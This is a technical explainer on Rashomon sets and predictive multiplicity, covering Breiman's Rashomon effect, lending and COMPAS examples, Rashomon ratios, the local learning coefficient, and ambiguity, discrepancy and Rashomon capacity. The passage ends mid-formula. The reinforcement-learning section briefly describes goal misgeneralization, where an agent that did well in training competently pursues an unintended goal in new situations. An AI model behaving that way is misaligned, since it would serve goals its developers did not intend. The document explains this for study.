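# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity: when many models, or many goals, fit the same training

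## Many models that fit the same data equally well

A Rashomon set is the set of all models in a given class whose error on a given dataset is within a small tolerance of the best model's. These models have nearly the same error, but they may rely on different information and may give opposite answers about the same person. The idea began in statistics and is now studied mostly in machine learning, where the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) found 80 papers that treat it as a central theme.

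### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a program uses cases with known outcomes to produce a rule for predicting outcomes that aren't yet known. Each case has inputs, such as an applicant's income or credit score, and an outcome, such as whether she repaid the loan. A model is a function that turns inputs into a predicted outcome. The model class is the set of functions the analyst decides in advance to allow, such as all decision trees with at most four questions, or every function that a neural network of a certain shape can compute as its weights vary. A loss function scores how bad each prediction is, and a model's loss is its average score over the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest loss function gives a mistake 1 and a correct answer 0, so the average is the error rate. A learning algorithm takes in data and returns one model from the class.

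Low loss on the training cases proves little, since a flexible enough model can memorize them, so analysts keep some cases back for testing. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman recalled a typical project from the 1970s, which was to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. The analysts randomly split 30,000 known compounds into a training set of 25,000 and a test set of 5,000, and their final decision tree was 95% accurate. A random split ensures that the held-out cases resemble the training cases, because both are samples from the same distribution, called the training distribution. Cases from outside it are called "off-distribution".

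The procedure ends with a single model, and people usually hope that the data determined which one. Standard practice can also rest on a weaker hope, which Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. If future cases come from the training distribution, and the data need no repair and no outside knowledge, then learning theory gives no reason to care which of several equally complex good models the algorithm returns, because all of them should predict about equally well on average. They may still differ in their predictions for particular cases and in what they rely on.

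### The film and the name

Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950) concerns the death of a samurai in medieval Japan. A bandit, the samurai's wife, the dead man himself (speaking through a medium) and a woodcutter give conflicting accounts of what happened. *Modal reduction principles* (2024), a logic paper that uses the film as a case, points out that each of the three main characters claims to have done the killing rather than blaming someone else.

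Breiman borrowed the title "Rashomon" for a problem in statistics. His paper, better known by its subtitle, "The Two Cultures", contrasts two ways of working. Statisticians in the first culture, to which he assigned 98% of the profession, assume a particular random process behind the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts. Breiman argued against the first culture by pointing to what he called the Rashomon effect, which is that a class of functions often contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error.

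Breiman's simplest example is linear regression. An analyst has 30 input variables and wants the best equation that uses only five. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and generally many of these equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three illustrative equations. Only one variable, the eighth, appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. An analyst who found the first equation would report a different list of important variables from one who found the second. Breiman saw the same effect with other kinds of models. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions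 with about equal test error.

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives a simple example of how this can happen. When two inputs rise and fall almost together, with a correlation of about 0.99, a model can use either one, or a mixture of both, and predict nearly as well. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn how the world works because, as Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, data modelers cannot determine which model generated the data.

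Modern methods still have this problem. Rudin and colleagues fitted seven kinds of model to credit histories from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, to predict who would default, and got test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. For four of the models, they then scrambled one input at a time and recorded how much the loss rose. Boosted trees (a model built from many small decision trees) and logistic regression differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point but depended on the inputs differently. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss by 18% for boosted trees and 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling a measure of the applicant's revolving debt raised it by 3% for boosted trees and 23% for logistic regression.

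### Two rules for a lender

Breiman cared mainly about explanations, but individual predictions also matter when a model is used to make decisions about people. In an invented example, a lender has records of 100 past applicants, all of whom received loans, so it knows who repaid. It is considering two rules for future decisions, one based on income and the other on credit score, and it checks which of the 100 applicants each rule would have approved.

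| Past applicants | Number | Income rule | Credit-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | 90 | right | right |
| Rules agree | 4 | wrong | wrong |
| Rules disagree | 3 | right | wrong |
| Rules disagree | 3 | wrong | right |
| **Total errors** | | **7** | **7** |

Both rules are 93% accurate, so the lender cannot choose between them on overall accuracy. Yet 6 of the 100 people would get a loan under one rule and be refused under the other. Neither rule is more accurate for these six people, since each is right about three of them.

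Suppose the lender adopts one of the rules and refuses a new applicant whom the other rule would have approved. If she asks why, the lender can cite its rule, but it cannot say that the rule has predicted better than the alternative. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase it credits to Black and colleagues (2022). In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) conclude that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

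### The definition and its four choices

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set by a single inequality. In slightly simplified notation:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the loss of model f on the data, L(best) is the lowest loss that any model in F achieves, and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. If ε = 0, the set contains only the models that achieve the lowest loss. If the loss is the error rate and ε = 0.01, the set contains every model in F whose error rate is at most one percentage point above the lowest.

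The set therefore depends on the model class, the loss and the tolerance as well as the data, and the lender can add or remove models by changing any of them.

Which models belong to the Rashomon set depends on the class being considered. If the class contains only rules with one cutoff on one input, and no such rule makes fewer than 7 errors, then both of the lender's rules belong to R(0). Suppose the lender also allows rules that combine income with credit score, and one of these makes only 4 errors. The best loss falls to 0.04, so at ε = 0.01 both of the old rules, which still make 7 errors each, drop out of the set.

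Whether two models tie depends on the loss. An error rate counts a bad loan and a wrongly refused customer equally, so the income rule and the credit-score rule can tie even if the first errs mostly by approving people who default and the second mostly by refusing people who would have paid. If the lender counts a bad loan as five times as costly as a wrong refusal, the credit-score rule has the lower loss.

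With a different 100 applicants, one rule might make 5 errors and the other 9. Semenova and colleagues compute the loss on the training set, while others use held-out cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) distinguishes the set that an analyst finds in a sample from the "true" Rashomon set, which uses the expected loss over the whole distribution. Nobody observes the whole distribution, so analysts can only estimate the true set.

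*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as a typical tolerance (ε). Marx and colleagues have a good reason for including models that do slightly worse than the best on the training data: one of them may do best in use. They advise setting ε wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model would do best in deployment, with confidence intervals as one guide. In the lender's example, an error rate of 7% measured on 100 people has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a rule with 8 or even 9 errors could easily turn out to be better than one with 7.

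Ganesh and colleagues find this definition too narrow. It fixes one model class, one data set and one loss, so it leaves out developers' decisions about how to collect and clean the data and which performance measures to check. They propose comparing models in pairs instead, and placing two models in the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold on every chosen measure. This covers more of what developers do, but pairwise closeness does not define a single set without a fixed point of comparison. If the threshold is one point, for example, model A can be within it of B, and B within it of C, while A and C are two points apart.

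### Measuring from a baseline model

The best model in the class is the natural point of comparison, but some authors instead use a baseline (or "reference") model and admit every model whose loss is at most ε above the baseline's. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give several reasons. The best model over the whole distribution is unknown. The mathematics is simpler if the baseline does not depend on the sample. There may also be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart for judging the severity of injuries in an emergency room, and any replacement has to be compared with it.

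Measuring the tolerance from a baseline instead of the best model can only enlarge the set, provided that the baseline belongs to the class, because no model in the class has a lower loss than the best one. If the lender's current rule makes 9 errors and the best makes 7, a tolerance of 0.01 admits rules with up to 10 errors when measured from the current rule, and up to 8 when measured from the best. Marx and colleagues use the classifier that the developer would normally deploy as their baseline. In their experiments they fit it to have the lowest possible training error, so the two definitions coincide. They call the resulting set an ε-level set. Other authors use "competing models" or "the set of good models" to mean much the same thing.

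### Large sets, conflicting predictions and new kinds of cases

It is tempting to treat a large Rashomon set as proof that good models disagree. It is no such proof. If no applicant earns between $30,000 and $31,000, then cutoffs of $30,100, $30,200 and $30,300 are different models that make identical decisions about everyone in the records. Models can even differ in substance without any conflict. Marx and colleagues draw two classifiers that agree on every training point although they give different weight to the two inputs, which is the Rashomon effect as Breiman meant it. They reserve the term predictive multiplicity for problems in which near-optimal models give conflicting predictions for the same case, as the lender's rules do for six people. (Their two measures of how much conflict there is, ambiguity and discrepancy, count the affected cases in different ways.)

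A larger Rashomon set can have less conflict between its models. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in groups of 100, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then kept the networks in each group that performed close to the best. Varying the starting weights often left fewer good networks, and these disagreed more about individual cases. Varying the data order or dropout tended to leave more good networks, with more similar predictions. The experiment covers only the models reached by 100 training runs per group, which may be a small part of the full Rashomon set, but it shows that the number of good models is a poor measure of how much they disagree.

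Models that agree on every past case can still differ on new kinds of cases. Suppose the lender's two rules had agreed on all 100 past applicants, and the lender then opens a branch in a city with many recent immigrants who earn good salaries but have no credit history. The income rule approves most of them, while the credit-score rule refuses most of them. The lender could not have found this difference in the old records, because they included no applicants like these. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) connects Breiman's effect to this kind of hidden difference, which D'Amour and his colleagues had studied under the name "underspecification".

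### Agents, rewards and policies

A lending rule makes one prediction per applicant. Other systems learn to act over many steps, and reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for them. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and it receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions: for each state, the policy gives an action or a probability for each possible action. The return is the total reward that the agent collects. As *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, tasks with no natural end need a discount, because otherwise the total could grow without limit. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is

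G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1.

Training a policy means searching for one with a high expected return, much as supervised learning means searching for a model with a low loss. The Rashomon set of policies therefore contains those whose expected return is at most ε below the best. Unlike a lending rule, a policy can often be described as maximizing a goal, meaning a reward or utility function that its choices serve. More than one goal may fit everything the agent did in training. This makes possible goal misgeneralization, in which an agent that did well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

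## Measuring the size of the set of good models

The lender compared two rules, but the class it chose from may contain thousands that perform about as well. An analyst can count them if the class is finite. When models have continuous parameters, such as regression coefficients, there are usually infinitely many good ones, so the analyst instead measures the volume they fill in parameter space, which has one axis for each parameter. This volume is a length for one parameter and an area for two. Semenova and colleagues wanted such measures mainly to find out when a simple model is likely to be among the good ones.

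### Counts, ratios and patterns

Suppose a lender has only five past applicants, with incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. The two poorest defaulted and the others repaid. The lender considers 70 rules, each of which approves everyone whose income is at or above a certain cutoff. The cutoffs run from $1,000 to $70,000 in steps of $1,000.

| Cutoff (thousands of dollars) | Number of rules | Applicants approved | Errors |
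|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 31–40 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 41–50 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 51–60 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 61–70 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, which allows one error in five, the Rashomon set contains 30 rules. That count means little by itself, because steps of $100 would have made it 300. The Rashomon ratio is the count or volume of the good models divided by that of the whole class. Here it is 30/70, or 43%, and it would be the same with steps of $100.

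The ratio is also the probability that a model picked at random from the class is a good one. For infinite classes, *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) defines it as a probability under a chosen distribution over models. The ratio depends on that distribution. If the lender also allows cutoffs up to $200,000, the ratio falls to 30/200, or 15%, although the same 30 rules are good.

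The pattern Rashomon ratio avoids this problem by counting distinct patterns instead of models, where a pattern is the list of predictions a model makes for the cases in the data. It divides the number of patterns that good models produce by the number that the whole class can produce. The lender's rules produce six patterns, one for each row of the table, and three of them are good, so the pattern ratio is 50%. It stays at 50% when the lender adds the higher cutoffs, since they all refuse everyone, which is already one of the six patterns.

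The pattern ratio is uninformative for very flexible classes. If a class can produce every possible pattern, its best model makes no errors, and the good patterns are those with an error rate within the tolerance. For 100 applicants and a tolerance of 0.05, about 79 million of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns have five errors or fewer, so the ratio is about 6 × 10⁻²³ whatever the data. Semenova and colleagues prove that the pattern ratio approaches this kind of limit as the class grows. The ratio is also hard to compute, because the analyst has to work out which patterns the class can produce. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concluded that none of the proposed measures of the set's size was both universal and simple to calculate.

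The ordinary ratio is easier to estimate, at least when it isn't tiny. The analyst draws models at random and records the share that are good. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 draws are enough to get within one percentage point of the true ratio with 95% confidence. But if only one model in a billion is good, those draws will almost certainly include none. Importance sampling helps by drawing mostly from regions where good models are likely and reweighting the results. For some classes of models, algorithms can list every good model.

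### Least squares, where the volume has a formula

Semenova and colleagues found an exact formula for the volume of the Rashomon set in one case, ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Without the penalty, ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares, and the derivation takes only a few steps.

Let X be the table of inputs, with n rows (cases) and p columns (features), y the list of outcomes and w the list of p coefficients. The summed squared error is |Xw − y|². Let ŵ be the coefficients that minimize it, and write any other choice as w = ŵ + d. Expanding the square gives

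|Xw − y|² = |Xŵ − y|² + 2dᵀXᵀ(Xŵ − y) + dᵀXᵀXd

The middle term is zero, because the slope of the error is zero at its minimum. A model is therefore within ε of the best exactly when dᵀXᵀXd ≤ ε. This inequality describes an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. Its half-length along each axis is √(ε/s), where s is the corresponding eigenvalue of XᵀX. Multiplying the half-lengths together, and then by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions, gives

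V = π^(p/2) ε^(p/2) / (Γ(p/2 + 1) √det(XᵀX))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The tolerance here applies to the summed error. For a tolerance on the average error, replace ε with nε.

With two standardized features whose correlation is r, the determinant of XᵀX is n²(1 − r²), so the volume is an area:

A = πε / (n√(1 − r²))

Raising r from 0 to 0.99 makes the area of the set of good models about 7.1 times larger. The circle of good models becomes an ellipse ten times as long as the circle and about 0.7 times as wide. Along its length, one coefficient rises as the other falls, which is the trade-off Parikh described.

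The extra area does not make the good models' predictions for the existing cases more varied. For any r, their lists of predictions fill a disc of radius √ε around the best model's list. The extra area matters only for new cases in which the two features differ. When one feature is high and the other low, the good models' predictions can spread ten times as far at r = 0.99 as at r = 0.

The formula does not include the outcomes y, so at a fixed ε the Rashomon set is just as large when the features predict the outcome almost perfectly as when they are useless. Semenova and colleagues point out that least squares is unusual in this respect. The volume does depend on the features' units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies income's coefficient, and so the volume, by 1,000.

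### Why a large set might contain a simple model

Suppose an analyst has a complex class F₂ and a simpler class F₁ inside it. F₂ might be all linear models, and F₁ those with a few whole-number coefficients. Semenova and colleagues first assume that F₁ contains at least one member of F₂'s true Rashomon set (the one based on expected loss), with a tolerance of γ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the lowest training loss in F₁ is at most

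L(best in F₂) + γ + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where b is the largest possible loss on one case. For error rates with 10,000 cases and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. A matching lower bound, which depends on the number of models in F₁, limits how far overfitting can push the training loss below the best that F₂ can truly achieve. The analyst can therefore search only the simple class and lose little.

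A larger Rashomon ratio makes the assumption more likely to hold. Suppose the analyst forms F₁ by drawing m models at random from F₂. If the true ratio is R, each draw misses the good models with probability 1 − R, and all m draws miss with probability about (1 − R)^m. For a class of 100,000 models with a ratio of 5%, the bound holds with 99% probability if F₁ has at least 104 models. F₁ needs at least 526 models at a ratio of 1%, and 5,156 at 0.1%.

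Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody chooses a simple class at random, so they also give a version that relies on approximation. It assumes that every good model has a simple model close to it, and that similar models have similar losses. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of models, and some simple model is close enough to the ball's centre, then that simple model lies inside the ball and must also be good. The more separate balls fit into the set, the more good models that are simple it contains. Distance is measured between functions, not parameters, so stretching the set in parameter space, as correlated features do, would not make room for more balls.

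Analysts usually find it hard to check whether these assumptions hold for a given problem, because they can only estimate the true Rashomon set and often do not know how well a simple class approximates a complex one.

To test the theory in practice, Semenova and colleagues took 38 public classification data sets and estimated the Rashomon ratio among decision trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. They also trained five standard kinds of model on each data set, including logistic regression, single trees and random forests. Wherever the ratio was relatively large, the five models had training accuracies within about 5 points of one another, and their test accuracies were close to their training accuracies. Where the ratio was small, the results varied, and sometimes all five models still did well. The researchers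 suggest that correlated features or an overly large model class can make the ratio artificially small.

These results support a link between large ratios and the success of simple models, but the random-sampling argument cannot explain it. The "large" ratios were around 10⁻³⁷%, or one tree in 10³⁹. A random sample would need more than 10³⁹ members to have a 99% chance of including a good tree. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) puts the number of possible trees of depth four on ten yes-or-no features at more than 9.3 × 10²⁰. A random sample of that size would have about one chance in 10¹⁸ of including a good tree. If simple models are often good, they must be more likely to include a good tree than a random sample of the same size.

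A tiny ratio can still leave a very large number of good models. There are about 10¹²⁵ fully grown decision trees of depth seven on ten yes-or-no features, even if no path tests the same feature twice. If one in 10³⁹ of them were good, there would be about 10⁸⁶ good trees.

The ratio also tends to fall as a class becomes more complex. When Semenova and colleagues increased the depth of the trees from one to seven, the lowest training error typically fell first, while the ratio held steady or rose. After that the error levelled off and the ratio dropped, because the class was growing faster than the set of good trees. They propose stopping at the turning point, where extra depth no longer buys much accuracy. (Noise in the outcomes can push analysts towards simpler classes, and so towards larger ratios.)

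### Why volume misleads for neural networks

In a neural network, many settings of the weights compute the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, so measuring volume in parameter space generally counts the same function that many times.

Rescaling has an even larger effect. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of unit, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights coming into such a unit and halving those going out leaves the network's function unchanged, and any other positive factor works as well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this to prove that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer lies in a region of infinite volume where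 the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum, provided that neither layer's weights are all zero.

The proof starts with a small box of weights around the minimum, all with nearly the same loss. Rescaling the two layers moves the box without changing the functions its weights compute. If the layers have different numbers of weights, some rescalings make the box arbitrarily large. If they have the same number, the box keeps its volume, but repeated rescaling produces infinitely many copies that do not overlap. The total volume is infinite in both cases, so volume cannot be used to distinguish one minimum from another.

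One remedy is to use a probability distribution over weights in place of ordinary volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, used the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that weights drawn from it have about a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of falling in a region around the trained weights where the network behaves almost identically.

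That keeps the total finite, but the answer still depends on how one writes down the parameters. The five-applicant example shows this with a single parameter. If the lender can choose any cutoff from $1,000 to $70,000, the good cutoffs run from $20,000 to $50,000 and make up 43% of the range. If length is measured on a logarithmic scale instead, the same cutoffs make up only 22%. Dinh and colleagues show that a suitable change of parameters can make a chosen minimum of a network much flatter or sharper than the others without changing any of the functions.

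### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure that smooth changes of parameters do not affect. Instead of asking how large the volume of good parameters is, it asks how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the idea to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. For small ε, the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum is approximately

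V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a positive integer. When m = 1, the logarithmic factor disappears, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases, so many nearby weight settings remain nearly optimal.

Lau and colleagues give two examples with two parameters. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the good parameters form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it stays close to zero along both axes and λ = 1/4. Halving the tolerance halves the good area in the first case but removes only about 16% of it in the second. When the loss rises quadratically in every direction, as in least squares with no redundant features, λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights don't change the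 function.

The coefficient λ does not change under a smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse. Near the minimum, such a change can stretch or shrink volumes only by a limited factor, which alters c but not the exponent. For the same reason, λ does not reflect some real differences in size. With two features whose correlation is r, the area of good models is 7.1 times as large at r = 0.99 as at r = 0, but λ is 1 in both cases. It drops to 1/2 only when the features are perfectly correlated.

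The exact coefficient is known for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits for one family. For other networks, researchers have to estimate the coefficient. Lau and colleagues do this by moving the weights randomly near a minimum and recording how much the average loss rises. A small rise means a low coefficient. Their estimates matched the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier, but its true coefficient is unknown, so those estimates are useful only for comparing versions of the network.

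The coefficient describes parameters rather than functions, so even an exact value would not give the number of different behaviours among the good models. For example, a model that predicts ax and one that predicts a³x, each with a as its only parameter, can both produce any straight line through the origin. If the true slope is zero and the loss is the squared error in the slope, exactly the same lines are good in both cases, yet λ is 1/2 for the first model and 1/6 for the second. (This does not contradict the invariance, because the change from a to a³ is not smoothly reversible at zero.) In the LessWrong discussion *my criticism of singular learning theory*, a defender of the theory accepts that the coefficient measures how complex a solution is relative to the model's parameters, not how complex the function itself is.

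The coefficient also does not show what a network will do off-distribution. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied small networks trained to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. They left out of the training data every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((", so a network could score perfectly in training by either checking the nesting or only counting the brackets. These two solutions have different coefficients, and the theory predicts that Bayesian learning will favour the solution with the lower coefficient when the losses are equal. But Wang and Murfet tested networks on the omitted strings to find out which rule each had learned.

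Scherlis and Belrose come closer to measuring behaviour. They estimate the size of a region around a trained network that contains only weights producing nearly the same outputs, whereas a region of low loss can also include networks that make different mistakes. Their estimate includes the constant that λ leaves out. But they compare outputs only on a chosen set of inputs, so two networks in the same region may behave differently on other kinds of input.

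## Measuring how far good models disagree

The size of the Rashomon set does not show how many people would get a different decision from another good model. Marx and colleagues count those people directly. They compare the baseline model with every other model in the set. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one good model's prediction differs from the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single good model differs from the baseline. With h₀ as the baseline and n cases:

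ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum, so ambiguity can use a different competing model for each person, while discrepancy must use the same one for everybody.

If the lender's baseline is the income rule and the credit-score rule is its only competitor, both measures are 6%, because the rules disagree about 6 of the 100 applicants. The measures differ if we add a third rule, based on years in the current job, that also makes 7 errors and disagrees with the income rule about 10 applicants, including 4 of the original 6. Discrepancy is then 10%, and ambiguity is 12%, because 6 + 10 − 4 = 12 applicants would get a different decision from at least one of the other rules.

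Discrepancy depends on which rule the lender uses as the baseline. If it is the credit-score rule, the discrepancy is 8%, because the job rule disagrees with it about 8 people. Ambiguity stays at 12% whichever good model is the baseline, because for yes-or-no predictions it is the share of people about whom at least two good models disagree.

### Why discrepancy has a limit

Two accurate classifiers cannot disagree very often. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question about the same person, exactly one of them is wrong. Every disagreement therefore accounts for one error by one of the models, and the number of disagreements cannot exceed the two models' errors added together. The baseline's error rate is L(h₀), and any other model in the set has an error rate of at most L(h₀) + ε, so

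discrepancy ≤ 2L(h₀) + ε

With a tolerance of zero, the lender's limit is 7% + 7% = 14%. The income and credit-score rules stay well below it because they share some mistakes. The exact number of disagreements is the total number of errors minus twice the number of people both rules get wrong, or 7 + 7 − 2 × 4 = 6. (With three or more possible outcomes, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. The limit holds anyway, because at least one of them must be wrong.)

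Marx and colleagues give an example that reaches the limit. They place 25 points at each corner of a square. Two diagonally opposite corners are positive and the other two are negative, so no straight line separates the classes. The best linear classifiers get three corners right and one wrong. There are four of these classifiers, and each misclassifies the 25 points at a different corner. Any two therefore disagree about 50 points, exactly twice as many as each gets wrong. Ambiguity is 100%, because at every corner one classifier's prediction differs from that of the other three.

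The limit applies only to the cases used to count the errors. A 7% error rate on the old records doesn't limit how often the rules will disagree about applicants at the lender's new branch.

Ambiguity has no such limit, because different models can change the predictions for different people. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, describe an extreme case with 1,000 people and a tolerance of one error in 1,000. The baseline is right about everyone, and for each person the model class contains a model that is wrong only about that person. All these models are in the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is therefore 100%, but replacing the baseline with any of them would change only one prediction, so discrepancy is 0.1%.

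This example also shows a weakness of ambiguity as a measure. Each competing model differs from the baseline only by getting one person's known outcome wrong, so there is little reason to trust its prediction for that person. High ambiguity is more troubling when the competing models correct some of the baseline's mistakes while adding others, as the lender's rules do.

### Predicting who will be rearrested

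Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight data sets from the American criminal justice system, each with 5,380 to 114,522 records. Seven concern rearrest, for any offence or for a particular kind, and one failure to appear in court. The researchers turned the inputs into yes-or-no features and repeated cases of the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common. They then fitted linear classifiers to 80% of the records and kept the rest for testing.

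To find the discrepancy, they searched for the linear classifier that agreed least often with the baseline while keeping its training error within the tolerance. For ambiguity, they searched separately for each person's most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction from the baseline. If that classifier's error was within the tolerance, the person counted as ambiguous. They used integer programming, which can prove that no better classifier exists, or bound the answer if time runs out.

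With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets. One set comes from ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. In these data, 44% of people could get the opposite rearrest prediction from at least one good linear classifier (ambiguity), but switching to any single one of these classifiers would change at most 17% of the predictions (discrepancy).

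The baseline misclassified 32.7% of the COMPAS training cases, so the theoretical limit on discrepancy was 66.4%, about four times the actual discrepancy. The two models stayed far below the limit because they made many of the same mistakes. Based on the published error rates, they shared errors on roughly a quarter of the cases.

Baseline error rates on all eight data sets were between 31% and 38%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models this weak leave much room for disagreement, so the same measures of disagreement could be much lower on an easier task.

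Ambiguity also differed by race in the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, at 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. Choosing the fairest of the good models did not settle which to use, because 102 of them came within one percentage point of the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and other groups.

Their last experiment tested a method that needs less computation. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS data with different penalties on the coefficients, and counted conflicts only among those models. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the full search. Ordinary training runs can reveal that good models conflict, but finding little conflict among them does not show that the whole set has little.

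### The range of scores for one person

Many models produce a probability instead of a yes or no, and two models can make the same decisions while giving very different probabilities. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun show two models that classify every point identically and have almost the same loss (0.41 and 0.42), but give one case risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. Ambiguity, as defined above, would be zero for this pair.

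They therefore compute each person's viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest risk any good model predicts for her to the highest. Good models may not produce every value in between. Two people's highest predicted risks may come from different models, so a lender cannot assume that everyone's risk could be at the top of its range at once.

To count conflicts between scores, an analyst has to decide how large a difference matters. Under one guideline for preventing strokes, doctors consider blood thinners for patients with a risk of 0.3% to 2.8% and prescribe them from 2.9%. A change of one percentage point could alter treatment there but would hardly matter in many other settings. Watson-Daniels and colleagues set a minimum difference, which they call the deviation threshold, and redefine ambiguity and discrepancy to count only changes at least that large.

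They applied these measures to logistic regression on seven data sets from medicine, lending and criminal justice. The results below cover three of the data sets, using a deviation threshold of 20 percentage points and models whose loss is within 1% of the baseline's.

| Outcome predicted | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

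Sleep apnea has the highest ambiguity and the lowest discrepancy. For almost every patient, some good model changes the predicted risk by 20 points or more, but each such model does this to very few patients. A clinic that replaced one good model with another would see few large changes, but it could not claim that any patient's score is the only one the data support.

Ambiguity in the rearrest results again differed between groups, but in a different pattern. It was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

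Ambiguity also depends on the measure of performance. For breast cancer, it was 35% among models with nearly the best loss and 45% among models whose AUC was within 0.5% of the baseline's. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with cancer higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.) Anyone who reports ambiguity should therefore give the performance measure and both tolerances.

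### Rashomon capacity

A range is easy to read when there are two outcomes, because one number describes each prediction. An image classifier with ten classes gives ten probabilities for each image. Hsu and Calmon wanted a single number for how widely the good models' probabilities are spread for one case, whatever the number of classes. They also wanted to avoid exaggerating small differences. With a 50% cutoff, probabilities of 49% and 51% lead to opposite decisions even though the two models hardly disagree.

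Their measure, Rashomon capacity, comes from information theory. Suppose we pick one of the good models at random and draw a prediction for an applicant from its probabilities, so that a model giving her a 40% risk of default yields "default" 40% of the time. If all the models give her the same probabilities, the choice of model carries zero bits of information about the prediction. If one model gives her a 100% risk of default, another gives her a 0% risk, and we are equally likely to pick either, the choice determines the prediction and carries one bit.

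For other cases the amount lies in between, and it depends on how likely each model is to be picked. The capacity is the largest amount of information that any set of picking probabilities can produce:

C = max over w of [ H(p̄) − Σ wₘ H(pₘ) ]

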